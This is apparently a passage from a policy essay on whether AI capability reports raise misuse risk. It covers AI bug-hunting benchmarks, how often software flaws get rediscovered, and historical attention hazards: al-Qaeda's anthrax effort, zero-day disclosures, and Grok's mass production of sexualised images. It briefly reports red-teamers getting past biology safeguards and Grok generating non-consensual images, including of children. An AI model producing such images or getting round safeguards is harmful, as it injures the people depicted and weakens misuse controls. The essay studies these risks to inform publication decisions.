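Fort then ran the scanner over the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, in 10 hours. The weekend's scans and tests cost under $100 in total model fees. But hundreds of candidates remained after the scanner's own review, and Fort examined only the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants. Some were real, previously unfixed bugs. Fort also scanned OpenBSD, but does not claim to have found the 27-year-old flaw again.

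For clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a security trainer independently reran Fort's scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both missed the flaw at first. On repeated tries, one model flagged it in all 17 scans, and the other model's review stage kept it in 11 of 14. False alarms were harder to get rid of. One full run reported 30 findings as valid, but when the author checked them all against the code, only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the famous one. An extra step that checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code cut the 30 to 5. When computing is this cheap, being told where to look mainly saves the labour of working through such a list.

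Niels Provos had an unusually good pointer when he tested his open-source workflow on faulty OpenBSD code, because he had added that code himself in November 1998. He described the test in a guest post for APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the bug from the code but couldn't confirm it by running the system. Confirming it took a stronger model and some manual steering from Provos. The same workflow later found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used projects, at $30 to $150 per investigation. One of them was an 18-year-old flaw that the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found. Nobody could have told the models where those were, although Provos chose the projects and helped to confirm some of the results.

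### Vaguer pointers

Capability reports usually name a field and a kind of task, and almost never a function in a program. Benchmarks that give models hints vaguer than a function name are therefore probably a better guide to how much such a report helps someone rediscover the capability.

In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had 27 models search whole code repositories, telling them only what type of weakness to look for. The best model scored 0.229 on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right files, and on 38.4% of the 500 tasks no model named a single correct file. Finding flaws is much easier when models are given the right files. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave small, cheap models the relevant files for 95 known flaws, and the best model found 65 in four passes. But the researchers work at AISLE, whose own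 AI tools had discovered all 95, so the set leaves out any flaws those tools had missed. The cheap models were also much weaker on code in C, the language used to write operating systems. The median model found 14 of the 45 flaws in C code.

Most of the difficulty seems to be in finding the right code. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) traced 75 known flaws through a scanning system that uses small models. Only 18 of the faulty functions got through the early filtering to the model that ranks candidates. That model placed 16 of the 18 in its top 25, but the lists were so short that random order would have placed about 11 there.

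Hints that give part of the answer often double or triple AI agents' success rates. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), agents exploited up to 13% of web flaws without a description of them and up to 25% with one. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5's first-attempt success rate at breaking into web applications rose from 19% to 36% when testers gave it the vulnerable addresses. In *CyberGym* (2025), GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of 1,507 known flaws from the code alone and about 9% when it also had a short description.

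A hint helps much only if it supplies a step the agent was missing. Across the agents in *AgentCyberRange*, giving them the addresses added 12 percentage points to the best-of-three success rate on web applications, and more specific hints about the flaws added only 3 more. On tasks that begin after a break-in, a map of the network added nothing on average, while hints about particular flaws added 13 points. One agent in *CVE-Bench* did better without the descriptions, because it found and exploited easier flaws than the ones the testers had described.

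### From software flaws to harmful uses

AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell security products, and each reached a conclusion that suits its business. Fort, of AISLE, and Vidoc argue that the system around the model matters more than access to the best model, and both companies sell such systems. Semgrep recommends software that picks out suspicious code before a model sees it, which is close to what it sells. Anthropic also had an interest in presenting Mythos Preview as exceptional. These interests affect the headlines more than the numbers used here, because Fort and Semgrep published their run-by-run results, including some that count against them. David and Gervais, who work at a university, also found that naming only the file gives a model little help.

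A bigger problem for applying these results to other kinds of misuse is that software flaws are unusually easy to check. A tester can run the program on a suspect input, and standard tools will report certain kinds of memory error when it crashes. When Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs found by an earlier Claude model to the makers of Firefox, every one was real. They don't have this near-perfect check for logic flaws, where a program does something its designers never intended but doesn't crash. A crash can also come from a flaw other than the intended one. Ding and Wu (2026) found in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* that GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the CyberGym tasks by the usual test, but only 78.8% once they checked that each crash came from the intended flaw.

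Brute force can replace a pointer when guesses are quick and cheap to check. Fort could scan 35,000 files because a wrong guess cost a fraction of a cent and took a few minutes to review at most. A person trying to misuse a model in biology might need weeks and a laboratory to learn whether one piece of advice was good. They can't try everything, so a good pointer could be worth more to them than it was to the models in these tests.

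But the strongest pointers in these tests named the exact function, which nearly locates the flaw. A careful capability report is far less precise, and a reader who learns only that a model gives good advice in some field still has most of the work to do. The twofold or threefold gains from partial hints are therefore a better starting guess for a report that names a field and a task than the 17-fold gain from naming a function. This is only a guess, because no one in these tests was looking for a way to misuse a model.

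Most of them also weren't people. A model will read dull code for as long as someone pays for it, and a tester can start a thousand copies, while the searcher in the earlier example gave up after five tries. Narrowing the search should therefore help a person who gives up easily more than it helps a model. It is less clear how much it would help an expert. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human security experts take about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, but that doesn't show how long they would need without the report.

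The tests also leave out motivation. A model handed a function looks for flaws because the prompt asks it to, so these results can't show whether a report would persuade a person to start looking. They apply best to cyberattacks, where an attacker who has already decided to act can use the same models and scanners as the testers.

A capability report usually names the model, which none of the hints in these tests did, and the choice of model can matter. Given the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 described at least two of the flaw's three parts in all eight of Semgrep's runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. A searcher who didn't know which of Semgrep's five models to use could try them all for a few dollars, so knowing the right one would save very little. But if each trial took a month in a laboratory, knowing it could save up to four months.

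## How often others find the same thing anyway

A pointer adds risk only through readers who would not have found the same thing themselves. The rediscovery rates used so far, such as 0.1% a month for an opportunist, are invented. Software security again comes closest to supplying real rates, because when two people report the same flaw to the same vendor, somebody has to notice and merge the reports, which leaves a record.

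### Estimates from before AI bug hunting

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same software flaw. Both were relevant to a debate about spying, because a government that keeps a flaw secret so it can break into computers is betting that nobody else will find it and use it against the government's own citizens.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private research group, which they treated as a stand-in for a national intelligence agency. As Ablon (2017) describes in slides for a security conference, they divided the years 2002 to 2016 into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they counted how many of the group's flaws other people had found and made public, removed those, and carried the rest into the next interval. The median share found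 and made public by others was 5.76% with one-year intervals and 0.87% with 90-day intervals. With all 14 years as a single interval, the share was 40%.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' own records to collect 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of these flaws, with shares ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

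| Share rediscovered | Within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, one group's secret flaws | not given | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The 12.7% includes every duplicate, however late it came, so it is not quite a yearly rate. But only 10 of Chrome's 195 duplicates arrived more than six months after the original report. The paper's first version gave a higher range, 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers lowered their figures after finding that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting the same bug twice.

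Most of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart compared public knowledge with one group's hoard of flaws worth building an attack on. They suggest that such a group looks for different flaws than public bug hunters do, and uses different techniques. Herr and colleagues looked for flaws reported by more than one person, in popular programs whose makers often pay for reports. Their count also stops when a fix comes out, because people gain little by reporting a flaw that everyone knows about. This may partly explain why the Chrome figures hardly rise after three months.

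Ablon and Bogart's data also hint at a higher rate. They estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, using a model in which the chance of exposure stays constant. That implies a yearly chance of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, which is within Herr and colleagues' range. Some of the difference from 5.76% probably comes from the counting method, since a flaw that the group found in the last month of an interval had only that month to become public. The 6.9 years may also reflect some flaws that the group published itself.

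Both studies probably undercount the people who knew. The blogger hboeck objects that nobody could work out what share of a hoard of vulnerabilities outsiders had discovered without seeing every other group's secrets. Ablon concedes in the slides that comparing several private hoards would have been better. Herr and colleagues miss what criminals find, because criminals don't report it, and they depend on patchy records. For example, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for years, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

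Duplicate rates can also overstate how often people find the same thing independently, and this error matters more for capability reports. Herr and colleagues doubt that all their duplicates were independent. When well-known researchers keep finding flaws in one component, other people conclude that it is a good place to look. Publicity can therefore account for some of the duplicates, and a publisher who assumes the same rate would hold without a report will underestimate what the report adds.

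The rate also varies with the kind of finding. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug hunters, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers, probably because less severe flaws are easier to find. Findings about AI models may follow the same pattern, since some take far less effort than others.

Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rediscovery rate could mean that flaws are either so plentiful that two searchers seldom hit the same one, or so hard to find that a second searcher seldom succeeds. A pointer adds much more risk in the second case, as in the earlier search example.

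### The Linux kernel in 2026

AI tools have since made duplicates much more common, at least in some places. The best-documented case is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, whose developers have long received sensitive reports on a private mailing list. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), long-time kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that the list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026, most of them correct. He also wrote that every day the list received reports of the same bug from two different people, "something that never happened before".

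"Never" may not be literally true, since at the rates Herr and colleagues found for browsers, the old list should have received a dozen or more duplicates a year. Still, the change is large. If Tarreau meant one duplicated bug a day, then between one in nine and one in four of the bugs had a second finder. That is similar to the 2017 range for browsers and Android, but over a much shorter period. This estimate is a guess based on a remark, since the kernel team has not published a count.

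On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained to the kernel developers of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". He wrote that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month ago (message reproduced in GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). The reports went to a private list, which made the duplication worse because reporters couldn't see what others had already sent (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*).

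An older version of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* asked people to keep a report off public lists unless the problem was already public or trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanner. In May 2026 Tarreau proposed adding "use of AI-based tools" to that exception, and Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another senior maintainer, approved the change. The current documentation tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public. The stated reason is that, in the security team's experience, such bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Torvalds wrote that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

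Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* describes a similar case outside Linux. A security researcher named Anand told an online shop about a flaw that let customers buy expensive goods for nothing, and the shop replied that ten other people had reported it over the previous six weeks. People tend to tell such stories because they are striking, so this one can't show how often eleven people find the same flaw.

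### Does that make the finding public?

Torvalds argues, according to heise online's *Linus Torvalds*, that if one person can find a flaw with an AI tool, another can too. This is a good rule for the kernel, where a single capable attacker who knows of a flaw can do a great deal of damage. Maintainers therefore need to know whether anyone else is likely to have found it. If someone probably has, keeping the flaw secret only slows the repair.

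A capability report raises a different question, because its risk depends on how many people have the finding and who they are. Suppose 100 other people are searching the same code, and each has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in a given month. The chance that at least one of them finds it that month is about 63%, so duplicates will be common. The kernel maintainers and both 2017 studies observe something close to this chance that anyone else finds the flaw. The rediscovery rate r in the formula for added risk is instead the 1% chance that a given person finds it.

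The people on the kernel list have also already chosen to search the kernel and have tools for it, so the figures leave out anyone who has never thought of looking for kernel flaws. The duplicates are good evidence that a report adds little for specialists scanning the same code, but we can infer almost nothing from them about the opportunists in the earlier table.

Even active searchers who could find a bug will not always find it. In Semgrep's test, five models given the whole FreeBSD file succeeded in only 2 of 40 runs. The kernel rule also covers all AI tools, including ones that few people have. A bug found with a restricted model such as Mythos Preview may stay unknown to everyone else for a while. The kernel documentation acknowledges that a reporter may have "valid reasons" to believe this, but still tells them to treat the bug as public.

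The maintainers still see a risk in publishing every detail of a bug that others could rediscover. They tell people who report bugs not to post a reproducer (a program or set of steps that triggers the bug) because it could cause unintended harm. They also note on the same page that AI tools can often generate one. A determined attacker could presumably use those tools too, so the rule makes most sense as protection against people who wouldn't make the effort.

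Kernel bugs also have a remedy that most findings about AI misuse lack. Maintainers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately, but may hold back the fix for an undisclosed bug for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Public disclosure therefore shortens the time attackers have to exploit a bug, at least against targets that install updates.

But a published fix can also show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises a report from 29 October 2026 in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. Users are unprotected during that gap, and cheap models make it more dangerous.

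Attackers sometimes find flaws without help from any publication. Ablon and Bogart recall that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four flaws in Microsoft software that the company had not yet fixed. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws in hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency's stockpile. Someone had already used one of the five in real attacks before the leak, and the software's maker had patched it. They warn against reading much into this 20% rate, since outsiders don't know how large the stockpile was or whether the leak was typical of it.

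The same history also gives a reason not to assume that attackers would have found a flaw anyway. Herr and colleagues mention that disclosures of the agency's flaws included the one behind the WannaCry worm. If WannaCry's makers had been able to find that flaw unaided, they could have attacked before it became public. However, that leak included working tools, which help attackers far more than a capability report does.

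### How long a closed model stays ahead

Outsiders' ability to repeat a finding about a closed model depends partly on when they can get a similar model without safeguards. In its October 2026 figures, Epoch AI puts the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The longer one comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI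 separately found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, about four months before GLM-5.2.

These estimates don't show whether the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. AISI had cautioned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By 30 September, just under six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3 had comparable hacking abilities.

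A publisher who keeps quiet about a closed model's hacking ability probably has about half a year before people can get something similar from a model that nobody monitors. AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use it better if they know what is coming. That favours publishing early. During the gap, readers who want to misuse the finding must also use the closed model, where the developer can watch for them.

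Using six months as the T in the formula would wrongly assume that the risk from a pointer ends then. An open-weight release changes what people can do, but they still have to work out what to try. Specialists will probably test the model within days, but at the invented rate of 0.1% a month, about 89% of opportunists would still not have the finding after ten years. A report published a year after the release could therefore add as much risk from opportunists as one published before it, or more, because they could then act on it without a developer watching.

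### Biology and chemistry

No published study appears to have measured how often people independently rediscover a way to misuse an AI model in biology or chemistry. The methods of the 2017 studies would be hard to apply here. Bug hunters report flaws to get them fixed, and often for money or credit, so duplicate reports collect in one place. Someone who discovers that a model is good at helping with a dangerous procedure has no comparable reason to tell anyone, and someone who intends to use that help has a strong reason to keep it secret.

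The closest thing to a count is the Wall Street Journal's finding that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about bioweapons and poisons. Some of them may have thought of asking without a capability report, but the finding doesn't show how many had read about the possibility first, or how many people with similar intentions never asked. It also concerns people who asked, whereas r concerns people who learn that the model is useful for a particular task.

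Evaluators such as Anthropic and AISI reach similar results in biology, but this resembles the kernel duplicates because these organisations were already looking in the same field.

The open-weight lag for biology is uncertain too. AISI's comparison covers only cyber tasks, and AISI warns against extrapolating from it to other capabilities. Broader measures give lags of a similar size. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag across capabilities at four months, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a model from June, about equal overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. An outsider may therefore be able to repeat a general finding about biological advice within months, and with fewer questions blocked, but nobody has measured how many would think to try.

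## Who acts when attention is drawn to a danger

Nobody can run an experiment on who takes up a dangerous idea after hearing about it, but there are a few historical cases. In the three below, the information or tool was already available, something drew more attention to it, and people then used it or tried to. Each case also has other explanations, and no case began with a capability report.

### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

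People who worry about attention hazards in biology often cite al-Qaeda as an example. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) gives three examples of how information could cause harm, and only the al-Qaeda one involves a real group pursuing a weapon.

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. He said the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but that "we" had noticed them only after the enemy "drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he wrote, by voicing again and again the fear that anyone could make such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get. The message was among the files on two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal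 reporter, later bought in Kabul from a seller who claimed they came from Atif's office.

This is very close to Bostrom's description of an attention hazard, and it comes from someone who wanted to use the weapons. The information was old and public. Zawahiri attached references to articles in three scientific journals and to three books, and asked Atif to find someone who could get hold of them.

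He didn't say which warnings he meant. In an account of the programme written for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest the source may have been William Cohen, then the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

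The link to Cohen is weak, because Zawahiri wrote 17 months after the broadcast and described repeated warnings. He could have heard others. The CIA's *Written Statement for the Record of the Director of Central Intelligence* (2002) lists testimony to Congress in 1993, 1996 and 1998 about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. If public warnings influenced Zawahiri, they probably did so together, which is closer to Esvelt's commons than to a single fatal disclosure. The warnings also continued. According to *Public Statements*, a list of the CIA's own warnings, CIA director George Tenet told a chamber of commerce dinner in June 1999 that bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons "a religious duty".

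In his memoirs, Tenet instead traces al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. If he is right, al-Qaeda was following an example, which Bostrom would call a template hazard, and the American warnings mattered less.

Neither account fits everything that al-Qaeda did in the early 1990s. Tenet's own statement to Congress reports that while bin Laden lived in Sudan, between 1991 and 1996, the group tried to acquire material for unconventional weapons and hired a physicist for nuclear and chemical projects. The New York Review of Books printed trial testimony in which a former member, al-Fadl, was questioned about his involvement in chemical weapons production in 1993 or early 1994, before both the Tokyo attack and Cohen's broadcast.

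The evidence can be reconciled if al-Qaeda already wanted chemical and nuclear weapons and the warnings led it to want biological ones too, or if Zawahiri's "we" meant only himself and the people around him. He may also have exaggerated the enemy's fears, since he seems to have been trying to interest Atif in the project.

Lewis and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they write that American concern over bioterrorism prompted the programme. Zawahiri wrote that the warnings made the group aware of the weapons, not that they caused it to seek them. Bin Laden had made his "religious duty" remark four months earlier. The warnings seem more likely to have helped steer a group that already wanted to kill on a large scale.

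The programme was small and went badly. Zawahiri and Atif started it in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri thought looking for a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way". His first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The second, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. He had to leave his laboratory in Kandahar when the United States and its allies intervened in late 2001, and the Malaysian police arrested him that December.

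Experts disagree about how serious al-Qaeda's anthrax project was. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's effort after 2001 to find out what weapons the group had, calls the project sophisticated in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*. He believes the leaders meant it for a mass-casualty attack in the United States. Harmouch (2026) also rejects the idea that al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons was theoretical or exaggerated. Accounts conflict on whether the group ever obtained a dangerous strain. Pita and Gunaratna stress that it failed to recruit scientists with access to microbe collections.

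On any of these accounts, the warnings showed al-Qaeda what to pursue but did not provide the skills, materials or money it lacked. A modern chatbot might have supplied some of the expert advice Zawahiri wanted, but it could not have given him access to a microbe collection.

The claim that caught his attention was also partly false. Pita and Gunaratna point out that even military programmes have found it hard to produce anthrax on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but spread only a harmless vaccine strain. Because the claim was partly false, it falls partly outside Bostrom's definition, but the exaggeration made the weapon look worth pursuing and may also have left the group unprepared for the difficulty.

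Lewis and colleagues mention an older case in which the country alerted had the means to act. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, they unintentionally informed Japan that they considered such weapons useful. Japan later developed them and used them in the Second World War. Lewis and colleagues give the case only half a sentence, so it is hard to tell how much the protocol influenced Japan compared with its other reasons.

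Attention to a danger does not always produce attackers. COVID-19 showed the whole world what a pathogen can do, and forced the US Navy to evacuate most of the crew of an aircraft carrier. Yet an assessment in CTC Sentinel (2022) judged that bioterrorism had been rare and would probably remain so, and that the pandemic was unlikely to change this appreciably. This was a forecast rather than a count of plots, but it is plausible because a pandemic gives people no reason to start wanting to kill strangers, whereas al-Qaeda already wanted to when the warnings reached it.

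### Software flaws after disclosure

Many more people act on news of a software flaw, and security companies can count some of what they do. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products to study attacks on flaws before their public disclosure. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws and checked whether any had reached a computer before the disclosure date. They found 18 flaws that had been attacked before disclosure, in Windows or Windows software and disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Eleven of them were not previously known to have been attacked that early.

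In these cases, only those who had found or bought the flaw had the information. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

After these flaws were disclosed, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files exploiting them each day, and the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to about 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that attackers produced the whole increase by repackaging the same files. They think it more likely that the makers of other malware adopted exploits already known to work. If so, many of the new attackers could copy a working attack but had not found the flaw, so they resemble the opportunists in the earlier example more than the specialists.

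Criminals also moved quickly. Bilge and Dumitras found that exploits for 42% of the flaws disclosed in those four years appeared in the data within 30 days of disclosure. They conclude that criminals watch disclosures closely.

This is by far the largest increase in the three cases, but attention explains only part of it, because a disclosure also identifies the product and the flaw. By then, a working exploit is already circulating for others to copy. A criminal who learned only that Windows had a serious flaw somewhere would have gained much less.

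The original attackers may also cause some of the increase. While a flaw is secret, an exploit can be worth up to $500,000, and its owner has good reason to use it sparingly to avoid detection. After disclosure, it loses value with every computer that installs the patch, so the owner may as well use it everywhere.

The counting method could also exaggerate the jump. Bilge and Dumitras counted files rather than people, and one group can produce thousands of variants. They relied on files that Symantec's products later recognised, so the count could miss a file that an attacker used against a few targets before disclosure and then abandoned. They also chose these flaws because someone had already exploited them. The increase after disclosure might be smaller for a flaw that has never been exploited, because there is no proven attack to copy.

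More attacks also need not mean more damage, because disclosure lets antivirus companies recognise an exploit and software makers fix the flaw. The files in this study are those that Symantec's products became able to detect. The increase is therefore better evidence of how many attackers respond to a disclosure than of how much harm they cause.

The data end in 2011, when a criminal who wanted to use a flaw someone else had found usually needed a working exploit or the skill to build one. Models such as GLM-5.3 can now cheaply turn a published fix into an exploit, so disclosing a flaw without an exploit might attract more of the people who could previously only copy attacks.

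A prompt that reliably got past a model's safeguards would be the finding in a capability report most like these disclosures, because readers could use it at once. A statement that a model gives good advice in some field gives readers nothing to copy, so the 100,000-fold increase is weak evidence of how they would respond to it.

### Grok and sexualised images

The people who misused Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed no technical detail. Users could ask Grok's public account on X, Musk's social network, to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. Tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent already existed elsewhere, and one forum hosted 43,000 fake sexual videos at its peak in 2023.

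On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a woman's undressed body superimposed on a SpaceX rocket. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

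Both totals include harmless images. Conger and colleagues used AI models to classify 525,000 of the later images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the later total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, estimated the share at 65%, or just over three million. It used a random sample of 20,000 images from a period that began two days earlier. Its figure is higher partly because it also included men and children and counted any picture of a person in swimwear as sexualised. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000.

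Conger and colleagues don't report what share of images were sexualised in the nine days before Musk's posts, so the growth in sexualised images is uncertain. But even if all 311,762 of the earlier images had been sexualised, 1.8 million would be nearly six times as many.

The best evidence about who made the requests is *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) of 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January. About 72% concerned images of women, and nearly all of those were sexualised. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated wording, including dozens of near-identical prompts that people seemed to have copied and pasted. By the account dates CIR gives, only six of the 20 heaviest users had joined X that year or the year before, and several had much older accounts. CIR had expected to find more accounts created to make such requests.

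This looks much more like ordinary users imitating each other than the work of a specialised group. The results were public, so anyone who saw an image could also learn of the method. However, CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which makes repeated wording more likely, and one hour may not represent the whole episode.

Musk's posts were not the only possible cause. Requests had begun rising in late December, before he posted, and X had introduced an easier image-editing tool that month. People would have discovered the tool without him, and nine-day totals can't separate the effect of his posts from that of the new tool. X was also unusually busy. Its head of product said on 6 January that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

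The timing still suggests that Musk made a large difference. Grok went from an average of about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000, and Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to the day of his posts. Few people can reach as many users, and he also encouraged them by joining in, which suggested that the platform's owner found it funny. An evaluator who publishes a warning about a model reaches far fewer people and gives no such encouragement.

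X's response shows the importance of safeguards. On 8 January it restricted image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly, even though the worldwide outcry had made the tool much better known. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, so the fall in public images overstates the fall in misuse.

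CIR also notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have basic safeguards against such requests, have been far less visibly abused. Some of that difference may only be in visibility, since people can use those tools without publishing the result. But the number of people who act on a pointer depends on how much work is left for them. On X, a user had to type one sentence, whereas two years of work and at least two recruits were not enough for Zawahiri.

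### Misuse prompted by a capability report

Showing that a capability report caused misuse would require evidence that someone read the report, or coverage of it, and tried what it described. It would also require some reason to think they would not have tried it otherwise.

The obvious evidence is in the threat-intelligence reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish about misuse they have detected. Even a detailed account of an attack may not show where the idea came from, because these companies can see what a user types into their models but usually have no record of what the user read beforehand. They also usually cannot detect misuse of open-weight models.

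The al-Qaeda case shows how much luck it takes to get this kind of evidence. Historians know what Zawahiri thought had drawn his attention only because he wrote to a colleague about it and a reporter happened to buy the computer that held the message. Someone who acts alone may never tell anyone what drew their attention.

A lack of documented cases would prove little, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that capability reports have prompted ten people to attempt serious misuse. Investigators have a 10% chance of catching each person, and a 5% chance of learning what prompted each person they catch. The chance of documenting any given case is then 0.5%, and the chance of documenting at least one of the ten is about 5%. With 100 such people, the chance of having no documented case would still be about 61%.

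Mowatt-Larssen warned of a similar mistake in 2010, when he wrote that analysts of terrorism tended to treat an absence of information as an absence of threat. He suggested several reasons why al-Qaeda had not followed the attacks of September 2001 with a weapon of mass destruction. Counter-terrorism might have disrupted its programmes, the weapons might have been too hard to make, or its leaders might have refused to settle for a small attack. Zawahiri had cancelled a plan to release poison gas in the New York subway in favour of "something better". Under any of these explanations, al-Qaeda would look from the outside like a group with no interest in such weapons.

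If publishing a system card led to anything like the 14-fold increase on X, the developer of a closed model would probably notice a surge of questions in the field concerned, although outsiders would learn of it only if the company told them. A handful of additional people asking about a dangerous subject would go unnoticed among the many who ask out of curiosity, for work or for a novel. In biology, a small effect is the one to worry about, because one capable person could matter more than thousands of idle users. But there may be no such effect, and the difficulty of detecting one is not evidence that it exists.

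## Which details of a report guide a misuser, and which publishers leave out

Publishers can't yet measure how many readers will act on a capability report, but they can choose which details to include. Most details that would help a misuser also help reviewers, the outside experts or officials who want to check the result and decide what to do about it. The table lists seven kinds of detail found in a typical report, and its last column shows how the Frontier Model Forum treats each one in its brief on biology evaluations.

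| Detail | What a misuser learns | What a reviewer learns | Forum's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Which model to open | Which product the result applies to, and who could fix it | Public, depending on the result |
| Field and subfield | Where the model is strong | Which experts and agencies need to know | Public, with the subfield in outline |
| Type of task | What to ask for help with | Whether the test resembles a real step towards harm | Outline public, full threat model for trusted networks |
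| Score against experts | Whether the advice is worth trusting | Whether the score is high or low | Public |
| Ranking against other models | Which models to skip | Whether the model adds to the risk from existing ones | No separate rule |
| State of the safeguards | Whether the model will answer | Whether the developer's protection works | General risk level public, specific weaknesses private |
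| Methods for drawing out the capability | How to get better answers | Whether a low score reflects the model or a weak test | Trusted networks |

These details matter most in combination. In the earlier example, with 20 models, ten misuse routes and one working pair, five tries had a 2.5% chance of success. A report that gave only the right model would leave ten pairs, and five tries would have a 50% chance. A report that gave only the right route would leave 20 pairs and a 25% chance. A report that gave both would let a misuser succeed on the first try. Leaving out either the model or the route therefore lowers the chance of misuse, but a reader may find the missing detail in another publisher's report on the same model.

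How well a model's safeguards work is probably the hardest detail to work out from other sources. Public leaderboards already rank models by general capability, so a ranking in a capability report often adds little for a misuser. Leaderboards don't show which models refuse harmful requests, and a misuser can't infer this from the scores. When the AI Security Institute compared models' results on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. In another test, its experts needed ten minutes to get past the biology safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute named neither system.

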